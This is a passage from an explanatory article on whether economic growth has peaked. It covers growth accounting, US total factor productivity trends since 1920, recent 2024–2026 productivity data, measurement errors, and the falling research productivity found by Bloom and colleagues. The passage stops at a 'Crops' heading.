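# Has economic growth peaked? Productivity trends and diminishing returns to research

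## What does it mean to say that economic growth has peaked?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure it as the yearly percentage change in gross domestic product (GDP), adjusted for inflation. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Productivity Growth* (2025) reports that US growth was relatively fast in the 1950s and 1960s, slower in the 1980s and 1990s, and slower again after 2000. Over the same decades, governments and firms put far more people and money into research. Several writers conclude from these two facts that the period of fastest growth is over. Some also doubt that growth would speed up sharply even if artificial intelligence (AI) did the research. Other writers accept both facts but disagree that the period of fastest growth is over.

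### Growth accounting

An economy can produce more because it uses more workers and machines, or because it gets more out of the ones it has. Growth accounting separates these two sources. Robert Solow, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, set out the method in 1957. He wrote an economy's output Q as

Q = A × f(K, L)

where K stands for capital (machines, buildings, software), L for labour, and A for everything that lets the same capital and labour yield more. A is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per unit of capital and labour combined.

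Nobody can observe A directly. Solow found its growth by subtraction, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in the handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*, describes essentially the same calculation for the official American figures:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's income share × capital growth) − (labour's income share × labour growth)

Suppose that output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and that a third of all income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers.

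| | Growth | Income share | Contribution to output growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 3% | 1/3 | 1.00 points |
| Labour | 1% | 2/3 | 0.67 points |
| TFP (the remainder) | | | 1.33 points |
| Output | | | 3.00% |

TFP growth in this economy is about 1.3% a year. Economists often call it "the residual", because it is what remains.

Statisticians use income shares as the weights because they can look them up and because, under certain assumptions, the shares equal elasticities, which cannot be observed. The elasticity of output with respect to capital is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1% and nothing else changes. In a competitive market, firms pay for a machine what one more machine would add to output, so if capital earns a third of all income, 1% more capital adds about a third of 1% to output. The Bureau states that it assumes perfectly competitive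 markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the capital and twice the labour produce twice the output. Where a few large firms can set prices, the shares differ from the elasticities, and the residual includes the difference.

Economists also use elasticities to describe research. Much of the argument about AI and growth depends on one of them, the percentage by which technology eventually rises after a lasting 1% rise in research effort.

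Labour productivity is a simpler measure, output per hour worked. In the example it grows by 3 − 1 = 2% a year. It grows faster than TFP because each worker has more equipment. Capital per hour rises by 2% a year, and a third of that, 0.67 points, goes into labour productivity growth. TFP growth provides the other 1.33 points. Better training also raises labour productivity without raising TFP, since the Bureau counts an hour of skilled work as more labour than an hour of unskilled work. If training improved the average hour by 0.3% a year, labour productivity in the example would still grow by 2%, but 0.2 points of that growth would be attributed to labour instead of TFP.

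Measuring output per hour takes fewer assumptions than measuring TFP, and the Congressional Research Service considers it more precise, but TFP matters more in the long run. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, explains why in *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*. A worker's second machine helps less than the first, and every machine needs upkeep, so eventually the extra output from another machine only covers its upkeep. Adding capital alone therefore cannot raise output per worker forever, but rising TFP can, and it also makes further machines worth buying.

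The worked example fits this account, since its capital stock grows at 3% only because output does. In Solow's model, without TFP growth, output and capital would both eventually grow at 1%, the growth rate of the labour force, and output per hour would stop growing. Growth accounting attributes a third of labour productivity growth to capital, but that contribution would eventually end without TFP growth.

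Crawford recounts that in the United States between 1909 and 1949, output per worker more than doubled while capital per worker rose by only about 30%. In his first estimate, Solow attributed 87.5% of the gain in output per worker to technical factors.

### What ends up in the residual

"Technology" is a loose name for A. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists technological change among the sources of TFP growth, but also efficiency improvements, economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources from one use to another. A country whose workers leave poor farms for factories can have fast TFP growth for decades without inventing anything. TFP can also fall without any loss of knowledge. One reader of Crawford's essay gave the example of Venezuela, where TFP fell as institutions decayed. Slower TFP growth alone therefore doesn't show that discovery has slowed.

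Measurement errors also end up in the residual, which Charles Hulten calls a "measure of our ignorance" in his history of the concept, *Total Factor Productivity*. Statisticians have to estimate how fast machines wear out and what services the remaining ones provide. If capital in the example really grew by 4% and they recorded 3%, true TFP growth would be 1.0% instead of 1.33%, a quarter less. Errors in output matter more because output enters the formula at full weight. If price indexes miss half a point of quality improvement each year, measured TFP growth is half a point too low.

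The business cycle also distorts the figures. In a recession a factory may leave machines idle and keep staff on with little to do, but the machines still count as capital and the paid hours as labour. If output falls by 2%, hours fall by 1% and the capital stock stays the same, the formula gives a 1.33% fall in TFP, even though the economy still has every technique it had a year earlier.

Utilisation-adjusted TFP corrects for how intensively firms use their machines and staff. The correction can be large over short periods. RSM, a consultancy, reported estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that TFP grew 2.62% in one quarter before adjustment and 4.99% after. A year or two of TFP data, adjusted or not, is weak evidence about a trend.

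### Growth rates and levels

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. At 2% a year it doubles in about 35 years, at 3% in about 23, and at 30% in less than three.

The claim that economic growth has peaked is about the percentage rate. Output, incomes and technology can all be at record levels and still rising after that rate has peaked. Yearly gains can also get larger as the rate falls, because the percentage applies to a larger base. Magnus Vinding, who writes on ethics and the long-term future, illustrates this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017). Using historical estimates in 1990 dollars, he puts world growth at 5.9% in 1965 and 4.0% in 1997. World output roughly quadrupled between those years, from 9.1 trillion to 36 trillion dollars, so growth added about 1.4 trillion dollars a year at the 1997 rate, compared with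 about 0.5 trillion in 1965.

The same distinction applies to new technology. A one-time improvement raises the level of productivity, but only a continuing stream of improvements permanently raises its growth rate. For example, an economy growing at 2% a year might gain an invention that makes all production 10% more efficient. If firms adopt the invention over ten years, growth rises to about 3% for that decade and then returns to 2%. If they all adopt it within one year, growth jumps to about 12% for that year and then returns to 2%. In both cases the economy ends up 10% larger than it would have been, and its long-run growth rate is unchanged.

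A growth explosion usually means growth whose rate keeps rising. Some authors instead define it by a fixed threshold, such as growth of 30% a year.

### Three claims

"Growth has peaked" can stand for any of three claims, and writers often slide from one to another.

- **Past peak:** growth rates to date were highest at some time in the past and have been lower since.
- **Falling yield:** each unit of research now produces less growth than it used to.
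- **Ceiling:** growth cannot exceed its past rates, whoever or whatever does the research.

Whether economic growth has peaked depends on the measure. Vinding's 2017 essay argues that growth in world GDP has peaked, because it fell from close to 6% in 1965 to about 3.5% three doublings of the economy later, a decline he regards as unprecedented over that many doublings. But world GDP also grows with population, and Tim Harford points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025) that world population growth was itself nearing its peak in the 1960s. The peak is much less obvious in American income per person. Timothy Taylor writes in the Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) that a line rising by 2% a year fits the whole period since 1870 fairly well, even though growth per person has been slower since 2000 than in the half-century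 before.

Some writers use the past record to forecast growth, and the economist Robert Gordon does so most firmly. Rogoff (2024), in *Debt Supercycle Versus Secular Stagnation*, summarizes Gordon's view as being that inventions with a large economic impact are becoming scarcer, with no end to the trend in sight. Tyler Cowen, who also wrote a well-known book on the slowdown, expects it to pass. Vinding was more tentative in 2017. He thought it overconfident to be more than 90% sure that the world would see higher growth rates again, but added that he was not claiming that growth had more likely than not peaked.

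*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the standard reference for the claim that research yields are falling. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort, and finds that it has declined. Crawford illustrates the definition with a company that has five salespeople, each bringing in $1 million a year, and sales that double annually. A year later it has ten salespeople, each still brings in $1 million, and sales are still doubling. Nobody has become worse at selling, yet the growth rate per salesperson has halved. Research productivity, defined this way, can likewise fall while each researcher contributes as much as before in absolute terms. Its decline does show that a constant number of researchers no longer produces a constant rate of technological growth.

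Crawford's main point is that this need not bring stagnation. By definition,

growth rate of technology = research productivity × research effort

so if research productivity halves while effort doubles, growth stays where it was, and if effort quadruples, growth doubles. The sum flatters the optimist a little, because faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner and so pushes research productivity down further. How much further is an empirical matter. Crawford names Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, as someone who infers from harder-to-find ideas that stagnation will continue. Even that inference concerns a world in which people do the research, and Karnofsky has also argued at length that AI could make growth explode.

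The past-peak claim does not establish a ceiling either, because growth rates may have fallen for a reason that a new technology would remove. Tom Davidson takes this view in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. He grants that growth in the most advanced economies shows no sign of speeding up and may be slowing down, but he still finds growth above 30% a year plausible this century. He argues that growth stopped accelerating when richer societies began to have fewer children, so that more output no longer led to more people and more ideas. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, although he expects tasks that resist automation to delay the gains. His view is more telling than Davidson's because he is one of the four economists behind the evidence that research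 yields are falling.

The argument against a growth explosion requires a ceiling on growth rates, or at least a strong probability of one. Few people assert outright that a ceiling exists. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* comes close, arguing that sustaining even 3% growth is so hard for advanced economies that much higher rates look implausible. Vinding (2021) leans the same way in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, citing Gordon, Cowen and the paper by Bloom and colleagues among his grounds. In a later essay, *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, he adds that computers have outdone people at more and more mental tasks for decades while growth rates have fallen. He considers each of these observations weak evidence on its own but finds them fairly compelling together.

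That is a reasonable way to argue even though the premises don't entail the conclusion, but it leaves the result a matter of judgement. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says it is unclear whether the long acceleration of the past or the recent slowdown should count for more. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, Tamay Besiroglu gives a 65% chance that growth becomes explosive once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and Matt Clancy gives 10% to 20%.

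Physical limits restrict how large an economy can become, but they leave open how fast it could grow before reaching them. Vinding's 2017 essay relays a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy that if energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century, it will exceed the entire output of the Sun within about 1,350 years. Growth at anything like the present pace must therefore end at some point. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that the world economy could one day double every week or two, in which case it would reach the limit sooner. To show that the growth rate itself has a ceiling, we would need evidence that returns to research fall too steeply for even a vast increase in effort to offset, or that something other than research would hold output back.

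## Has productivity growth fallen, and is it recovering?

Total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States grew fastest between about 1920 and 1970. Since then it has grown at roughly half that rate or less, so on this measure growth is past its peak. It is harder to tell whether a recovery has begun. Output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but TFP has improved less, and the latest estimates that correct for how intensively firms use workers and equipment show TFP falling slightly.

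### The record since 1920

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), a history of American living standards, Robert Gordon argues that important inventions are becoming scarcer. He attributes the decades of fast growth to a cluster of late nineteenth-century inventions, including electric power, the internal combustion engine, running water, the telephone and modern chemicals. Firms and households took decades to make full use of them. Many factories, for example, first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. They only later gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor.

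Much of this could happen only once. A house gets running water once, and passenger travel got faster from the horse to the jet airliner but has not since. Computers brought a second burst of growth in the 1990s, but it was smaller and did not last long. In the words of a summary in the Centre for the Study of Living Standards' *International Productivity Monitor* (2026), Gordon considers digital technology "less effective in improving living standards" than running water, electricity, automobiles and washing machines.

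The table combines Gordon's averages with those in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026).

| Period | US TFP growth, % a year | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1920–1970 | 1.9 | Gordon |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6 | Gordon |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0 | Gordon |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4 | Gordon |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

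Gordon's figures cover the whole economy, while the Bureau's cover only private business outside farming. The Bureau's figures therefore leave out government, where statisticians record little productivity growth because they value many public services at what they cost to provide. This tends to make business-sector figures higher, so the 1.0% for 2019–25 does not mean that growth is back at the pace of the 1990s revival.

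The exact break years are a convention. Economists usually date the first slowdown to 1973. For the second, *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth* (Gordon and Ryu, 2026) cites John Fernald, who built the San Francisco Fed's quarterly TFP series and found a break at the end of 2004. Moving a boundary by two or three years changes the averages slightly but not how the periods rank.

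Gordon finds that between 1920 and 1970, TFP grew fastest in the 1940s, which he credits partly to what manufacturers learned from war production. Even in the revival of 1994–2004, TFP growth was only about half its 1920–70 average. But his history also shows that early productivity statistics can badly understate the importance of new inventions. TFP grew slowly between 1890 and 1920, even though electric light and the motor car already existed.

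Productivity growth peaked later in Europe and Japan than in the United States. Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat built the Long-Term Productivity Database, which goes back to 1890. Their paper *Productivity Trends in Advanced Countries between 1890 and 2012* (2016) describes one large wave of productivity growth and a later, much smaller one. The large wave reached the United States between the world wars and the other rich countries only after 1945. Western Europe and Japan had their fastest growth in the 1950s and 1960s. The small wave came with computers and was clearest in the United States.

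Much of the post-war growth in Europe and Japan came from adopting techniques that American firms already used. A country that is catching up can grow faster than the leader without discovering anything new, and its growth slows as the gap closes. The European and Japanese peaks are therefore weaker evidence about the pace of invention than the American one. Catch-up cannot explain the American fall from 1.9% to 0.6%.

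Growth in all these economies was weak again in the 2010s, but for different reasons. Ahmed Bounfour and five colleagues summarise, in the *International Productivity Monitor*, a study by Ian Goldin and others that splits the slowdown in labour productivity into its components. In the United States, both TFP and capital per worker grew more slowly. Slower TFP growth was the major factor in France, while in Japan growth in capital per worker slowed significantly.

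### The latest figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that American TFP grew by 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Its breakdown of output per hour shows where the slowdown came from.

| Percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More capital per hour | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Changes in workers' skills | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| **Growth of output per hour, %** | **3.0** | **2.2** |

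The columns do not add up exactly because the Bureau rounds each entry. TFP accounts for most of the fall in growth of output per hour from 3.0% to 2.2%. In the year when output per hour grew 2.2%, TFP growth was only slightly below its average since 2019.

Newer data exist for output per hour than for TFP. On 5 November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. This was well above forecasts, according to Mutikani in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, but growth over twelve months was only 2.1%. The twelve-month rate had slowed from 2.9% two quarters earlier, as reported by Fleming (2026) in *Q1 2026*.

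Longer averages are more encouraging. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). TFP growth rose by about 0.4 percentage points between nearly the same periods, which accounts for a little over half of the 0.7-point increase in output-per-hour growth.

Fleming sees signs of a productivity revival. He estimates that output per hour was growing at a trend rate of 2.5% a year in early 2026, the strongest since the revival of 1997 to 2005, though he notes that no recent period has matched the mid-1940s to the mid-1960s. He calculates the trend with a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which separates slow-moving changes from short-term swings. Such filters are least reliable at the end of a series, where a few strong quarters can raise the estimated trend and later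 data may lower it again.

All these figures may be revised. Within three months, the Bureau raised its estimate of growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. It calls its 2025 TFP figure preliminary. On the day it published that figure, it also issued *Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries — 2024* (2026), which incorporated new employment and population data.

Immigration could distort the numbers in a way that revisions might not remove. Fleming explains that firms often count unauthorised immigrants in payroll surveys but leave them out of the unemployment insurance reports that the Bureau later uses to correct those surveys. If the corrected figures miss hours that people worked, output per hour looks too high. A steady undercount would not affect the growth rate, but Fleming thinks the undercount may have grown in 2024 and 2025. If it did, some of the recent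 improvement is measurement error.

### Why output per hour can rise while adjusted TFP falls

Over the four quarters to mid-2026, output per hour grew by about 2.0% and total factor productivity (TFP) by 1.1%, while utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.42%, according to the 10 August 2026 version of the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page. These figures are consistent with one another.

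| Year to 2026 Q2 | Percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Growth of output per hour | 2.0 |
| Less: more capital per hour and better skills | −0.9 |
| TFP growth | 1.1 |
| Less: harder use of machines and staff | −1.5 |
| Utilisation-adjusted TFP growth | −0.4 |

Capital grew by about 3.0% and hours worked by about 0.4%, so capital per hour grew by about 2.6%. If capital earns a third of income, this alone adds nearly 0.9 percentage points to the growth of output per hour. This pattern is consistent with firms spending heavily on data centres and software while hiring few people.

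The second deduction is the correction for utilisation. Statisticians cannot directly measure how long every machine runs or how hard people work, but they can measure the length of the working week. A firm that needs more output quickly tends to lengthen hours, demand more effort and run its machines longer at the same time. Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball therefore used changes in hours per worker to estimate changes in effort and machine use, and Fernald turned the method into a quarterly series.

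By this estimate, utilisation rose by about 1.5% over the year, which more than accounts for the 1.1% rise in measured TFP.

The fall of 0.4% is uncertain. The estimate assumes a stable relation between the working week and effort, and the San Francisco Fed leaves out corrections for imperfect competition and for the movement of resources between firms because quarterly data are too limited. The quarterly figures also vary widely, from +2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 to −2.19% in the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau's later revision could also make the fall smaller. If output in the second quarter of 2026 grew 0.7 points faster than the August data showed, and the estimate of utilisation stays the same, the yearly figure rises by nearly 0.2 points, to about −0.2%.

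Still, the adjusted series is evidence against attributing the rise in output per hour to faster technological progress. More equipment and higher utilisation can each raise output per hour for a while, but firms cannot raise utilisation indefinitely.

### Recognising a new regime

Averages by decade make productivity growth look as if it stays fast or slow for long periods, with short transitions between them. Economists call these periods productivity regimes. The practical question in 2026 is whether the United States has entered a fast regime.

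*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (Abdelrahman and Foerster, San Francisco Fed, 2026) uses historical data to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of high productivity growth. Its statistical model assumes that growth varies from quarter to quarter around an average, which stays the same for years before shifting to a higher or lower level. For the end of 2025, the estimated probability of being in the high-growth regime was about 57% using output per hour and 21% using utilisation-adjusted TFP, which Abdelrahman and Foerster regard as the more fundamental driver of growth. They conclude that neither estimate is high enough to declare a new regime.

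It is hard to tell from the data whether TFP growth has recovered, because it varies so much. Suppose yearly growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, independently from year to year. A six-year average would then typically miss the true trend by about 0.6 points, more than the improvement from 0.6% in 2007–19 to 1.0% in 2019–25. Telling a trend of 1.6% from one of 0.6% with reasonable confidence would take about nine years of data, almost as long as the roughly ten-year revival that began in the mid-1990s.

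The 1990s are the main source of optimism. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, recalls Robert Solow's quip from the 1980s that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth revived some years later. Abdelrahman and Foerster found that output per hour began to pull away from TFP around the middle of 1996, much as it has done recently. When they reran their model on data ending in 1997, it gave rising probabilities of a surge but no certainty, even though the surge was already under way. Output per hour gave the more optimistic signal then too. Economists at the time knew even less than this exercise suggests, because it uses revised figures that they didn't have.

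The comparison shows that the present data are compatible with an early boom, but not that a boom is likely. Abdelrahman and Foerster looked at one episode that they knew had turned out well. To judge how well the pattern predicts a boom, we would also need to know how often it appeared without a boom following. Output per hour will grow faster than TFP in any investment boom, whether or not the investment pays off.

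### Could mismeasurement explain the slowdown?

Some economists think that productivity never slowed as much as the statistics imply, because official figures miss much of what new technology provides. For this to explain a slowdown, it is not enough that the figures are too low. They must have become too low by a larger margin than before:

true slowdown = measured slowdown − increase in the understatement

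If statisticians understate annual growth by half a percentage point in both periods, the measured slowdown is still the right size. If they understate it by half a point in the earlier period and a full point in the later one, the measured slowdown is half a point too large.

**Price indexes.** Statisticians measure growth in real output by dividing the value of sales by a price index. If a laptop costs the same as last year's but is much faster, a good index records a fall in price, and real output rises. *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper by Enghin Atalay, Ali Hortaçsu and two colleagues, looks for indexes that miss such improvements by comparing consumer price indexes with the producer and import price indexes used to measure industrial output. In industries where technology changes quickly, the consumer indexes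 show less inflation, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics appears to put more work into adjusting the consumer indexes for quality.

The paper then uses data on what industries sell to one another to trace the effect through the economy. It concludes that official figures understate TFP growth by 1.4 points a year in durable manufacturing (such as cars, machinery and electronics) and by 0.3 points in nondurable manufacturing, and slightly overstate it elsewhere. The overstatement arises because other industries buy manufactured goods, and if those goods are better than the official indexes imply, these industries use more real inputs than the figures show. The 2025 version by Atalay and colleagues estimated larger errors of 1.7 and 0.4 points in manufacturing, and no error outside it.

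These errors are large, but manufacturing produces only about a tenth of American GDP. Even if the durable-goods figure applied to all of manufacturing, the correction would add only about 0.14 points to economy-wide growth. Some methods of growth accounting weight an industry by its total sales instead, which makes manufacturing's weight around two and a half times as large and raises the correction to about 0.35 points, though the overstatement in other industries would then reduce it. Both corrections are much smaller than the fall in TFP growth after 1970, which was about 1.3 points.

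The more serious objection is that the error has not grown. Gordon and Ryu applied similar corrections to manufacturing before and after 2010, using separate research by the economist David Byrne for computers.

| Manufacturing output per hour, % a year | 1987–2010 | 2010–23 | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official figures | 3.3 | −0.3 | 3.6 points |
| With corrected prices | about 4.8 | 0.7 | 4.1 points |

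The corrections remove a puzzling apparent decline in manufacturing productivity after 2010. But they add more to growth in the earlier period than in the later one, which makes the slowdown half a point larger. Gordon and Ryu think this is part of a general pattern. The Bureau has improved its price indexes over the decades but can rarely apply the improvements to older data, so past growth was probably more understated than growth today. If so, better measurement would make the mid-century peak even higher.

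The choice of dates reduces the measured manufacturing slowdown more than the price corrections do. Firms cut hours so sharply in the 2008–09 recession that manufacturing output per hour jumped by 8.0% between 2009 and 2010. Splitting the data at 2010 puts this jump in the earlier period and the rehiring, which held down productivity growth, in the later one. When Gordon and Ryu split the data at 2005 instead, the slowdown falls from 4.1 to 3.5 percentage points, and to 2.5 points if they also leave out the computer industry. Atalay and his colleagues likewise find that a few computer-related industries account for nearly all measured growth in manufacturing TFP since 1987, and for its later decline.

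**Imported parts.** One measurement error does make the slowdown look larger than it was. When a manufacturer replaces an American component with a cheaper imported one, price indexes tend to miss the saving. The firm then seems to use fewer parts than it does, and its TFP growth looks too high, an error economists call offshoring bias. Gordon and Ryu estimate that this bias fell by 0.4 points a year after 2010, so manufacturing TFP growth slowed by 0.4 points less than it seemed to. They infer this from the gap between the growth of total output and the growth of output net of materials, which narrowed from 1.2 to 0.8 points. Reductions in wasted material would also create such a gap, so 0.4 points is better read as an upper limit. Manufacturing is only a tenth of GDP, so the effect on national TFP growth is small.

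**Health care.** A constant measurement error also matters more if the industry it affects becomes a larger share of the economy. Calvin Ackley and colleagues, also in the *International Productivity Monitor*, measure health care by the health that patients gain instead of the number of treatments, and find substantial productivity growth that official statistics largely miss. The sector now makes up about 17% of American GDP, up from about 7% in 1970. If statisticians had always understated its productivity growth by two points a year, the error in the national figure would have risen from 0.14 to 0.34 points, which would account for 0.2 points of the slowdown. That is a minor part of a 1.3-point fall, and the shrinking share of manufacturing has the opposite effect.

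The largest estimates of missing growth come from investment that accountants do not record as investment. A firm that buys new software also has to train its staff and reorganise their work. The hours they spend on this count as labour input, but the better-organised firm does not count as output, so measured TFP falls below its true value. When the reorganisation pays off years later, output rises, but the asset responsible is not counted as an input, so measured TFP growth is too high. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021 because the error first dips and then rises, like the letter J.

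Bounfour and colleagues write the error as

measured TFP growth − corrected TFP growth = θ × measured TFP growth − θ × (g − k)

where θ is intangible investment as a share of output, g is the growth rate of that investment, and k is the growth rate of ordinary capital. Let θ be 10%, measured TFP growth 1% and k 3%. If intangible investment grows by 15% a year, the right-hand side is 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1, so official figures understate TFP growth by 1.1 points. If it grows by only 3%, the error is +0.1 points and the understatement is gone, however large the investment has become. To hide growth for decades, unmeasured investment would have to outpace ordinary capital for decades.

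To estimate what the accounts leave out, the same authors relate the stock-market value and debt of listed firms in five countries to the assets on their books between 2006 and 2020. If a dollar of software goes with more than a dollar of company value, they treat the excess as the value of unrecorded training and reorganisation. By their estimates, official US figures understated TFP growth by up to 1.4 points a year because of software alone. Including research and organisational capital raises the maximum to 1.6 points, in 2019. In Germany and Britain the software error stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period, and in France and Japan they could not identify one.

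The 1.6-point estimate is more than twice the fall in Gordon's averages after 2004, from 1.0% to 0.4%, but it is the highest value in the period, not the average. Using a different method, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had put the peak error from software at 0.7 points for the years after 2006. The new estimates also depend on the stock market valuing firms correctly. High share prices can reflect monopoly profits or investor optimism as well as hidden assets, and both were high for American technology firms in 2019. Where a country's estimated value for a dollar of research or software was below one dollar, the researchers replaced it with the average for all five countries, because they thought negative hidden investment made no sense. They report that using exactly one dollar instead does not change their conclusions.

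The data also begin too late to show how far the error grew. Firms in the late 1990s were also buying computers and reorganising around them, so official figures probably understated growth then too. An understatement that averaged 0.4 points during the revival and 0.8 points afterwards would explain 0.4 points of the 0.6-point slowdown, but one that averaged 0.8 points in both periods would explain none of it. The J-curve could therefore account for anything from none to most of the American slowdown since 2004. It can hardly explain the larger fall after 1970, when firms owned little software, and it does not explain the slowdowns in Europe and Japan, where there was so little hidden investment.

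The argument is stronger for the present. Bounfour and colleagues expect AI to produce a larger J-curve in the United States than elsewhere, because American firms invest much more in it. If they are right, official figures are again missing part of what firms are building, and the weak TFP numbers for 2025 and 2026 understate actual growth. But the theory also implies that some of the faster growth since 2019 is a delayed return on the software investment of the 2010s. If hidden investment is holding down measured TFP growth, that growth should rise well above its recent average once the AI investment boom levels off.

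## How much more research does the same growth now take?

American research effort rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while TFP growth fell by a little under half, according to the working paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). In the final journal version, the standard study of falling research yields, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) still concluded that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve everywhere they looked.

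### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues track research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by research effort. They use it to test an assumption that Paul Romer's 1990 growth model shares with many later models. In Romer's model, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and doubling their number permanently doubles the rate. If that is right, research productivity should show no trend.

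Data on research usually record money instead of people, so Bloom and colleagues divide R&D spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. They call the result the number of effective researchers. It is the number of people the whole budget could have paid for at that wage, although some of the money actually goes to equipment and materials.

Estimates of research effort depend heavily on whether spending is divided by a wage or a price index. Suppose a field employs 1,000 researchers at $100,000 each, and wages double over 35 years while prices stay the same. The same 1,000 people now cost $200 million instead of $100 million. Adjusted only for inflation, research would seem to have doubled and research productivity to have halved, even if those 1,000 people kept the technology growing at a steady 2% a year. Dividing spending by the wage gives 1,000 researchers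 in both years. It also adjusts roughly for talent, because less able researchers usually earn less and so count for less.

Bloom and colleagues examine narrow fields as well as the whole economy because national totals can be misleading. Suppose an economy has 10 products and 100 researchers, ten to each product, and every product gets 2% better each year. If it later has 20 products and 200 researchers, each product can still improve by 2% a year, but research productivity calculated from national totals would halve. In the late 1990s, several economists defended Romer's assumption with models of this kind. If they were right, research productivity should be steady within a single product such as corn.

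Data from narrow fields can exaggerate the decline in research productivity across the economy. Each field may eventually run out of easy improvements while new fields, from steam power to gene editing, keep the economy growing. Research productivity would then fall in each field but hold steady overall.

### The whole economy

For the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure research output by average TFP growth in each decade and input by investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the period from 2000 to 2014, effective research grew by 4.3% a year and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or just over 5% a year. At that rate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research that often to keep growth steady.

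The factor of 41 is the product of two changes:

23 (rise in effort) × 1.8 (fall in TFP growth) ≈ 41

Most of the decline therefore comes from the rise in effort, so errors in measured growth make little difference to it. Suppose TFP growth was 1.8% a year in the 1930s and 1.0% in the 2000s, which is about the right ratio, and statisticians have missed some of the recent growth. The table includes an error of half a point and one of 1.6 points, which is what Bounfour and colleagues estimated for unrecorded investment in 2019, the highest value in their data.

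| Missing from recent growth | True recent growth | Fall in research productivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.0% | 41-fold |
| 0.5 points | 1.5% | 28-fold |
| 1.6 points | 2.6% | 16-fold |
| 40 points | 41% | None |

With half a point added, research productivity halves about every 15 years instead of every 13 or 14. If research productivity had stayed constant, TFP would now be growing by 41% a year.

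Errors in the count of research could matter more. More inventors worked outside formal laboratories in the 1930s, so some research may have gone uncounted. If statisticians missed half of all research then and miss none today, research effort rose only 11- or 12-fold and research productivity fell about 20-fold. But the result does not depend on the 1930s data, because research productivity fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, which is also about 5% a year.

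Research productivity has not declined steadily, however. It rose slightly in the 1990s because TFP growth recovered so strongly. Between the 1980s and the 2000s it fell by a factor of only 1.7, entirely because research effort rose. At that pace it would take more than 25 years to halve, about twice as long as the 13 years that writers usually quote.

### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that growth rate as constant from 1971 to 2014, while effective research at the main chip firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. With growth held constant, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

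The chip result is therefore only as accurate as the count of chip research, and it is hard to decide what to count. About 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in 1970, but only 8% were in 2010. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba worked on many other things throughout. Bloom and colleagues therefore used patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned semiconductors, and tried several versions of the estimate.

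| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| Every firm's research, weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer memory-chip firms at half weight | 11-fold |
| All research at chip specialists, with conglomerates and newer memory-chip firms at half weight | 26-fold |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold |

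The figure for Intel reflects the growth of one company, which did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The other estimates of the rise range from 8-fold to 26-fold. The lower end seems safer than the well-known 18-fold estimate, because it leaves out non-semiconductor research at Intel and similar firms. Even an 8-fold rise means research productivity fell by 4.8% a year.

### Crops

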